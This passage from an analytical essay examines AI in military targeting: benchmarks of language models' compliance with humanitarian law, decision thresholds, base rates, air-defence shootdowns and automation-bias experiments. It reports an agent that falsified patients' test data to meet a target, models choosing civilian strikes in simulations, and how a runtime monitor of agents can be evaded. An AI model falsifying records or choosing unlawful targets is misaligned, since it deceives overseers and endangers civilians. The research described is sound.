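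Applying the law is harder. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for a course of action in 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92% of the points where a legal constraint applied, and the small model Llama-3.2-3B at 31%. Compressing the small model to run faster on a laptop cut its score to 7.5%, so a test at headquarters may be a poor guide to how the version in a vehicle will behave. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations. Models that noticed more of the relevant constraints also complied more often, and the researchers infer that most violations come from failing to notice that a rule applies. Three of the tested models also did the scoring, using checklists written by military lawyers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

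Whether a model refuses openly illegal orders is a poor guide to this ability. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 requests for violations of humanitarian law, and most of the models refused over 90% of them. GPT-4o refused more than 98%. But in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put GPT-4o and two other models in charge of countries in a simulated crisis. They chose from 30 actions, including strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp, and all three chose some civilian targets. The average expected harm per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 deaths early in the crisis to 27.7 late in it. Nobody had asked for an illegal strike, so the models had no such request to refuse. These models are old by now, but the difference between the two tests would matter for newer ones too.

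Models struggle to follow long lists of rules, so writing every rule into the prompt is an imperfect remedy when they fail to notice rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with lists of 10 to 160 simple rules, such as including or avoiding a certain word, and found that by 80 rules, no model produced a single response that obeyed them all. That standard is strict, since a model that independently obeyed each rule 99% of the time would satisfy all 80 in only about 45% of responses, but the models fell well short even of that. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, estimated that GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow about 37 or 38 word-replacement rules at once while applying them correctly 95% of the time. Stronger models can presumably follow more, but ROE are much harder to apply than a word list, and an order may contain dozens of them.

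Models may also break a rule they have noticed. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models civilian office tasks with constraints in the system prompt and a performance target that was hard to reach honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 violated no constraints in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 violated them in 62.8% of its runs. One model had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. It declared the other 25 patients' test results data errors and rewrote them so that those patients qualified. If a military agent under pressure to fill a target queue had permission to edit the list, it could defeat the 500-metre test in the same way, by falsifying a clinic's coordinates.

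Sources of pressure other than performance targets can also lead agents to break rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that longer tasks and unreliable tools were enough to make agents break more constraints in travel planning, and that compliance with users' explicit requirements fell more than compliance with common-sense ones. This is a problem for ROE because a commander's special restrictions are explicit requirements that an agent could not infer from common sense.

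A sounder design has the language model read and propose actions, and leaves the blocking to separate code. Kekatos and colleagues built such a monitor for AI agents in military staff work, and it clearly descends from Arkin's governor. It splits each written rule into a part about place, a part about time and order, and a part about the meaning of text, then checks every action on a copy of the situation before the agent carries it out. In their example, an agent planning medical evacuation flights obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each step is acceptable by itself, but the notes on the cargo list mention ammunition, and an aircraft carrying ammunition may not fly under a medical marking. To stop the crossing, a monitor has to keep a record of the marking, check the text of the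 notes and track the aircraft's position.

In simulation, the combined checks stopped every attempted violation in the cases tested and raised no false alarms, while checks on only one or two aspects let many violations through. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails if an agent has tools outside the monitor's reach or if someone can forge the evidence. The monitor is strongest on rules like the five in the table. Recognising excessive harm requires separate code, which nobody has written.

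*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that instructions mostly change how readily a model refuses, rather than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. If the same holds for targeting, an instruction like "when in doubt, do not nominate" would raise the threshold for nominating a target. The system would nominate fewer farm lorries but also fewer launchers, with little improvement in telling them apart.

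### Where to set the threshold

Any system that acts on uncertain identifications can mistakenly strike something that is not a lawful target or let a real threat go. Let p be the probability that an object is a lawful target, Lw the loss from a wrongful strike and Lm the loss from a missed threat. Assume for now that correct decisions cause no loss.

- If the system engages, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Lw.
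- If it holds fire, it misses a threat with probability p, so the expected cost is p × Lm.

Engaging has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × Lw < p × Lm. Adding p × Lw to both sides gives Lw < p × (Lw + Lm), and therefore the rule is to engage only if

**p > Lw / (Lw + Lm)**

The threshold depends only on how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed threat. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. The formula may be most useful in reverse, since a threshold of t implies that a wrongful strike is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed threat. Somebody who leaves a classifier's threshold at 0.5 has treated killing a farmer as no worse than losing sight of a launcher, perhaps without noticing. Michael Santoro argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that armed forces should decide in advance how to weigh these two errors.

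The score on the screen may not equal p, however. A score of 0.9 is a probability only if about nine in ten of the objects that receive it are lawful targets. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that when a model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert, the failure can be hard to detect. The model may still produce scores of 0.9 there, and those scores will pass the threshold.

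Even if p were exactly right, the formula could recommend an attack that the law forbids. The threshold falls as Lm rises, so if missing a threat were nine times as bad as a wrongful strike, the formula would recommend engaging at any probability above 0.1. Under the rule on doubt, however, a man who is probably a farmer does not become a lawful target just because the rocket he might be carrying would do terrible damage. States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status, and danger to a commander's own troops may affect what she can reasonably do to check, but it doesn't follow that a large enough danger overrides the presumption. The formula also offers only two choices, engage or hold, while the law on precautions requires feasible steps to verify the target. If the drone can circle for another minute at little risk, the commander should often wait even when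 p is 0.95.

The formula does not account for proportionality, because it has no term for bystanders. If p is 1, meaning the vehicle is certainly a launcher, the result is to engage whether the launcher is in an empty field or beside a full school. Adding a term for expected civilian deaths would require a fixed exchange rate between deaths and military advantage, but destroying the same launcher may be worth much more an hour before an offensive than a day after a ceasefire. An officer can defend a judgement about that value to a lawyer or a court, whereas a fixed rate would only show what someone had assumed beforehand.

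### Why most alerts can be wrong

Probability also depends on how many real targets there are. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the valley road and 20 of them are hostile. The software detects 90% of the hostile vehicles and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others.

- Of the 20 hostile vehicles, it flags 18 and misses 2.
- Of the 980 harmless vehicles, it flags 49.
- It therefore raises 67 alerts, of which 18 are correct, or about 27%.

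The software is 95% accurate because it sorts 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, but only 18 of its 67 alerts (27%) are right. Software that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate. An officer could misread "95% accurate" as meaning that 95% of alerts are right. A threshold that required a 0.9 probability that a vehicle is a threat would rule out striking on an alert alone. If a missed threat counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful strike as nine, striking all 67 vehicles would cause 49 × 9 = 441 units of harm, while ignoring every alert would cause 18.

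The alerts are still useful because they cut the number of vehicles an analyst must review from 1,000 to 67. A second check would also help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 87% of the vehicles that passed both would be hostile, but that is still short of 0.9. The two means of identification in rule 31H do not make their mistakes independently. To reach 0.9 with a single check that still found 18 launchers, the software could raise only two false alarms, or about one per 500 harmless vehicles.

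The share of alerts that are right depends on the area, even when the software stays the same. If the villagers have left the northern zone and 200 of every 1,000 vehicles there are hostile, the software flags 180 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so about 82% of alerts are right. This gives the brigade a reason to relax the rule in the north. But an alert from the south looks the same on the screen and is far less likely to be right.

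### Who chose the balance of errors

In the drone company, several people may have influenced this balance. The supplier's engineers chose the training images and a default cut-off. If they left the cut-off adjustable, the brigade's staff could raise or lower it as a mission setting. If a language model drafts the nominations, whoever wrote "flag anything suspicious" or "when in doubt, leave it out" in its prompt also shifted the balance, without setting a number. The company commander, who answers for the strike, may have had no part in these choices.

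A red marker on the map looks the same to the officer whether the cut-off is 0.5 or 0.9. Displaying the software's score helps only if the score is a true probability for this valley in this season. She would learn more from a line stating the cut-off, who set it and when, along with the recent record, such as "67 vehicles flagged on this road, 18 confirmed". Even then she would see only the false alarms. The two launchers that the software missed don't appear on the screen, and she may find out about them only when they fire.

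The analysts' checks under rule 31G supply that record. Under rule 31H, the record stops just as the commander begins to depend on the software's labels, unless she keeps some analysts checking.

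## What air defence systems show about rules set in advance

Air defence is probably the longest record of people using force under rules set in advance and applied by a computer. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces this record to the late 1950s, when a US network called SAGE turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each target. In the 1980s the US Army introduced its Patriot missile batteries and the US Navy its Aegis combat system. Both have automatic modes for raids too large for people to handle. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, groups them with Phalanx, a ship's close-in gun, as weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot.

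### Modes, criteria and vetoes

A radar track gives an object's position, course, speed and altitude, but a person or a machine still has to decide what the object is. Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps by sending a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the transponder may be broken or switched off.

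Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), set out the modes of the two systems side by side. In simplified form:

| Who does what | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software labels the tracks | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
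| Software picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Software fires and a person can halt it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

"Doctrine" here means a conditional rule stored in the ship's computer. Crews switch these rules on and off, so the same ship can go from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop within a day. The difference matters most when the operator is distracted, because he then fails to fire in the third row but fails to stop the system from firing in the fourth. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, has described the system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", although an override alone puts the human on the loop.

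### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data tapes to establish what the system recorded and which buttons the crew pressed.

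The rules made it hard for crews to judge an airliner harmless. A task-force order required them to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The ROE required positive identification before an attack unless an aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Supplementary guidance warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack by a craft that seemed to be behaving normally.

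The ship's automatic identification rule was much narrower. It would have labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" only at 55,000 feet or higher and at 1,150 knots or faster. The airliner flew at about 380 knots and never reached 14,000 feet, so it met neither condition. An operator gave it the enemy label by following the written order.

Counting from take-off, events ran roughly as follows:

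- **Minute 0:** The ship's radar picks up the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labels it.
- **Minute 3:** The identification supervisor sees an IFF code that the crew associates with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announces a possible F-14. He has left his equipment's range setting on the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flies on, so the code probably comes from a military aircraft on the ground.
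- **Minute 4:** The ship reports an F-14 and its intention to fire at 20 miles. Headquarters agrees but orders a warning first. An officer calls out that the track may be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him.
- **Minute 5:** The aircraft passes the 20-mile point, and Rogers holds fire.
- **Minute 6:** A petty officer starts reporting that the aircraft is descending. The system shows it climbing through 11,000 feet.
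- **Minute 7:** Rogers turns the firing key. The missiles hit at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

Rogers had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. Much of his attention was on the gunboats, and one of the ship's guns had jammed.

The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it, yet several members of the ship's crew remembered that it had. One operator recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet when the aircraft was ten miles away, but the system recorded 12,950 feet at that range. Fogarty concluded that another sailor who remembered 7,800 feet was recalling the altitude of the falling wreck, half a minute after the missiles hit. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are already convinced of a story unconsciously distort new data to fit it. Fogarty also allowed that the petty officer might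 simply have read out ranges, which others mistook for altitudes. The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he relied on the reports. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not display altitude.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much this mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe has a point, but it counts against the rules, because if even a steady climb could not have cleared the airliner of suspicion, hardly any evidence available in those few minutes could have done so.

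On the Vincennes, Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and using a transponder code that both civilian and military aircraft can use. CSET gives the system too much credit when it says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognise this. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew also entered the track into the system as an F-14, and the system then displayed that mistaken label to everyone who looked at the track.

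The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of the crew judged the aircraft to be a commercial flight, and the captain considered it no threat to his ship. He was not in a gunfight, but his judgement shows that the data could be interpreted differently.

Fogarty found no negligence, held that Rogers had acted within the ROE, and recommended leaving them unchanged. But Crist ordered a correction to the instruction to assume that every track from Iran was an enemy.

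### The Tornado and the Hornet

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.

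The computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might use. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, sent an IFF query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

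The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without a direct link to headquarters, not that the weapon selected its own targets.

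FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained. The ministry considered them fully trained, but to deal with generic threats rather than to recognise Iraq's weapons or spot false alarms. They had been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Breaking Defense reported that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time and fired unless a human overrode them, but according to the ministry, the crew decided to launch. The ministry's account is probably more reliable, since the British inquiry had witness statements from both countries. A human was therefore most likely in the loop when the Tornado was shot down, as one certainly was for Iran Air 655.

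US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the ROE and without negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the ROE, but concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. Both findings can be true because the ROE let the crew defend themselves against an anti-radiation missile, and the computer's label was nearly all the evidence they had that one was coming. When mistaken classification criteria produced the wrong label, the rules therefore allowed the crew to fire.

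Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that investigators blamed operators at two batteries. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that both batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. Soldiers had also broken standard launch procedures, though the public summary of the inquiry gave no details. Breaking Defense adds that by then the Army had introduced new measures to put humans firmly in control. Those measures did not correct the misidentification. As with the two means of identification in rule 31H, the second battery's agreement was weak confirmation because both batteries used the same kind of equipment.

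Breaking Defense counted 11 Patriot launches in the war, two of which brought down allied aircraft. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Patriots destroyed all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged. That success at the system's main task did not show that it could tell a returning jet from a missile.

### How the Navy and the Army trained their crews

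CSET attributes the Patriot crews' trust in the system partly to how the Army organised them, and describes the Army as having a bias towards the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. Critics later faulted the training for rote drills that gave crews little practice in judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave operators little reason to doubt it. The Navy, which CSET describes as having a bias towards the human, assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and taught them that equipment fails.

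The contrast is useful but slightly too simple. The Navy manual that CSET quotes dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. It warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but it also tells a crew short of time to assume that a contact without the correct reply is an enemy, so sailors could doubt their equipment and still treat the aircraft as hostile. One Navy disaster and two Army ones, 15 years apart and in different missions, also cannot show which approach is safer, and CSET does not claim that they do.

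The Vincennes crew should have relied more on their displays, and the Patriot crew less on theirs. Neither "trust the machine" nor "question the machine" is a good general instruction, because a crew under pressure doesn't know which mistake it is about to make. Both crews needed a second piece of evidence that was quick to read and independent of the first. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The ministry thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the Patriot crew in Kuwait more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

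Both crews also treated silence as a sign of hostility. The airliner's pilot was busy with take-off and two air traffic controllers, and probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency. If he was, the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. The Vincennes sent other warnings on a military frequency, although the Navy's briefing had said commercial aircraft would not answer there. The Tornado could not reply because of a fault its crew didn't know about. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide how to treat missing information, just as whoever writes a no-strike rule has to decide what it requires when a drone loses its position fix.

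CNAS suggests that better software for combining data might have prevented the Vincennes disaster. That is plausible for the altitude error, because the ship already had the correct altitude. It is less convincing for the mistaken identification of the aircraft as an F-14, because the supervisor's error would have been among the data the software combined. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot cases partly to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software, which suggests that the next system could have similar faults.

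### From radar tracks to the valley road

Air defence is in some ways easier than nominating targets on land. A radar track comes with a speed and an altitude, many aircraft carry transponders, and airliners fly published routes. A farm lorry has no transponder and can be parked anywhere. Rules for targets on land are also less complete, because more of them depend on things software cannot check, such as hostile intent.

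US practice reflects this difficulty. According to CNAS, designers have limited autonomous weapons to fixed libraries of target types and restricted how far and how long the weapons can search. Even with such limits, the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but defence leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or on longer missions. This decision suggests that success in air defence is a poor guide to how software that only nominates launchers as targets will perform on land. It is not evidence against such software, because LOCAAS would have attacked by itself.

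In other respects, people who approve targets on land have an advantage. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide, while a commander may be able to watch a parked lorry by drone for an hour. An incoming missile can sink a ship, so it justifies a lower threshold for firing than a lorry that threatens nobody at the moment. Urgency is therefore a weaker excuse for a mistaken strike on land, unless a long queue of nominated targets leaves the commander only seconds for each.

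Mistakes may also be harder to discover on land. The Vincennes first reported shooting down an F-14, and within hours its headquarters learned that an airliner was overdue in Dubai. Crowe's initial public account still described the aircraft as diving, flying too fast and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported, until Fogarty's investigation corrected him. If a commander wrongly strikes a lorry in a remote valley, it may stay in the records as a rocket launcher, which would make the software's error rate look lower than it is.

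## How an AI recommendation influences a commander

The officers aboard the Vincennes overlooked a correct altitude on their screen. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado instead believed a wrong label, which is an example of automation bias. This bias can also lead people to miss what a machine does not flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine has the better record. The strict red line against AI influence would rule out automation bias, but it would also require commanders to disregard advice that is more reliable than their own judgement.

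### Six routes of influence

Software can influence the decision about the lorry beside the farmhouse in at least six ways, listed here roughly in the order in which they take effect:

1. Collection: the drone films one valley and not the next, so the commander can decide only about vehicles that passed its camera.
2. Omission: the software leaves out any vehicle that scores below its cut-off, and its map may show a launcher without the school bus that stops beside it every afternoon.
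3. Ranking: the vehicle at the top of the queue gets her attention first, and the one at the bottom may get none.
4. Confidence: a score of 0.9 or a solid red marker can make an identification look firmer than the evidence behind it.
5. Default: if approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five, tired people will tend to approve.
6. Pace: the faster nominations arrive, the less time she has for each.

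Talbert (2026) gives the example of the clicks in *The Triage Trap* and considers omission the most neglected of these routes. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, she sees only one target because the software has already filtered out the others. Training her to be sceptical would help with automation bias but not with the triage trap, because she can't question the removal of targets she was never shown.

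Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, saw a small example of this while playing on the enemy side in an exercise. His team's AI system was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras when a man from the other team left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The system moved that camera's feed down the list, below feeds with stronger matches. An analyst found the man only by rewinding the footage after another sensor indicated that he might have left.

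Confidence is a problem partly because software can obscure where its information came from. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford war-gaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on their uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the underlying data.

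The pace of AI recommendations can change a campaign even if it doesn't distort any single decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has promised that humans will always make the final decision to shoot, and has praised AI tools for cutting work that took hours or days to seconds. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) compares a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that finds 50 in a day. A single commander reviewing 50 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each.

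A long queue of AI-recommended targets might change what a commander does even if she had plenty of time. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back, sometimes only because they lacked the capacity to strike everything. Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany argue that fast target production erodes this restraint. With a full queue, a commander may stop asking which targets are worth attacking and start asking why she shouldn't attack the next one. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

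Software can also influence officers who never see it. In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, and aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the mistake. Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That seems premature, because CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the AI. A rule about how commanders should treat AI recommendations might not have helped, because the officers planning the boarding received an analyst's report.

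### Informing and steering

A more workable rule would allow software to inform a commander by giving her evidence she can weigh, but not to steer her decision by other means, such as a preselected button or an unnecessary deadline.

One way to tell them apart is to imagine explaining to the commander exactly how the software changed her decision. If she called off the strike because old images showed patients arriving at the farmhouse, she would stand by that reason. If she approved it because "approve" was the large green button, she would probably want to decide again.

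Ranked lists are harder to classify. Suppose the software has found three vehicles:

| Vehicle | Chance that it is a launcher | People nearby | Ready to fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | A clinic 200 metres away | No |
| B | 85% | Nobody | No |
| C | 75% | Two farmers | Within minutes |

An AI system might list three vehicles as possible targets. Vehicle A would come first if the list were sorted by certainty, B if it were sorted by risk to bystanders, and C if it were sorted by urgency. All three lists would be accurate, but if the commander has time to consider only one vehicle, whoever chose the sorting order has largely chosen the target.

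A ranked list of targets seems to inform a commander rather than steer her if she can see how it is sorted, can sort it another way, and has time to read all of it. A single "priority score" that combines certainty, urgency and risk to civilians is closer to steering, because someone has already made trade-offs that the law leaves to her. A staff officer who ranks targets makes the same trade-offs, and commanders have long relied on such officers. But she can ask the officer why B ranked above C and expect an answer that reflects how the officer decided. If the software can show her how it weights each factor and let her change the weights, much of the difference between the software and the officer disappears.

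The decision is even harder when nobody understands the AI's plan. An essay in War on the Rocks describes a possible future in which commanders become the agents of an AI whose strategies may be brilliant but incomprehensible. If such a system had won 95 of 100 exercises with plans that looked foolish, a commander could reasonably rely on that record and let it route her supply convoys. The record would not be enough for a strike, because she has to judge whether the expected civilian harm from that particular attack would be excessive, and to do so she needs to know what the plan would hit and what it would gain.

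An AI system can steer a commander in ways that are harmless or even welcome. Arkin's ethical governor held fire unless every test succeeded, and a targeting screen could similarly hold fire if the commander doesn't respond. This default would make a distracted commander more likely to hold fire without giving her any evidence for doing so. Few people would object, though the crew of a ship under missile attack might, because a missed prompt could leave the ship undefended.

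An interface can also steer a commander in ways she can see. She may notice that approving a recommendation takes one click and questioning it takes five, and still approve it because she is tired. Labelling the recommendation as AI-generated would not prevent this.

### Measuring how far advice moves someone

Researchers often express the influence of advice as a single number:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)**

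Suppose the commander thinks there is a 40% chance that the lorry carries a launcher. The system gives 90%, and she moves to 80%. She has moved 40 of the 50 points between her estimate and the system's, so the weight of advice is 0.8. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the system, a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its figure, and a negative weight would mean she moved away from it. The measure is unreliable when the two estimates start close together. If she had begun at 89%, a shift of one point towards the system's figure would give a weight of 1.

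The weight can decide the strike. Rearranging the formula gives

**final estimate = initial estimate + weight × (advice − initial estimate)**

If a wrongful strike is three times as bad as a missed threat, the rule from the valley-road calculations favours striking only when the probability of a threat is above 75%. The commander starts at 40%, and the AI's advice raises her estimate by 50 percentage points multiplied by the weight she gives it, so she needs a weight above 0.7 to pass the threshold. At 0.8 she reaches 80%, and the rule favours striking. An equally careful officer who gave the same advice a weight of 0.6 would reach only 70% and hold fire.

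Neither officer is obviously wrong, because the right weight depends on how much the advice adds to what the commander already knows. In the valley-road example, the software flagged 90% of launchers and 5% of harmless vehicles, so an alert was 18 times as likely for a launcher as for a harmless vehicle. If that alert were independent of the evidence behind her 40% estimate, her odds would rise from 2:3 to 12:1, or about 92%. If the software had analysed only the video she had just studied, the alert might add very little, and she should hardly change her estimate.

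Heavy reliance is therefore an error only when the advice is bad. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a human in front of a machine is not enough to make it safe. Kahn gives the example of US Navy pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick of an F/A-18 during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft more reliably than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely.

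For this reason, an average weight or an average rate of approval can be badly misleading. Suppose two officers each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and each accepts 60. One accepts 60 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. The other accepts 48 right and 12 wrong, or 60% of each, which is no better than choosing at random. Only separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations reveal the difference. Armed forces can rarely calculate these rates in combat, where the truth about a target may never emerge, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know the right answers.

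### Experiments on following wrong advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published one of the best-known early tests in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave people a simulated flight task, some with only the instruments and others also with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. Those who had it made errors of omission, missing events that it failed to flag, and errors of commission, following its recommendations when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

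The computer's reliability was probably part of the problem, since people have little reason to keep checking the dials when a warning light is nearly always right. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) quote in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an armed force improves its software, its officers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

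*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest military-themed experiment, recruited roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails, and did five practice rounds with feedback. They then judged ten pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. After most answers, they received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the advice as either extensively tested or still in testing.

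Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. A well-tested human analyst influenced them most, but when the adviser was still in testing, they changed their answers more often for the AI than for the human. Participants who got every practice picture wrong switched in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. That may be right, but switching isn't necessarily an error, because half of the advice was correct. It is more useful to look at how often switching helped. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background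 in AI corrected a mistake in only about half of the switches that changed the result, which is about what chance would produce. Those with the most background did so in nearly 70%.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, civilians changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages include trials where the advice was right. For trials where it was wrong, the estimates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

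The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The researchers think military education and training in AI may explain this, though they say the study cannot prove it. The cadets had also volunteered, were better at the task (77% correct in practice, against 52% for the civilians), and took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common.

The software on the valley road raised 49 false alarms. Even an officer who accepted only 8.3% of them, the cadets' rate, would approve strikes on about four harmless vehicles, and one who accepted 18.2% would approve about nine. Identifying pictures of aircraft is a very different task from approving strikes, so these figures only illustrate how a small error rate adds up over many alarms.

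The description of the adviser also affected the cadets, who switched almost twice as often when told it had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told it had not (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, though outside the experiment a record of testing is normally good evidence. An armed force that puts "extensively tested" on a targeting screen will probably make its officers rely more on the software, whether or not anyone has tested it for the place where they are using it.

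### Experiments on ignoring right advice

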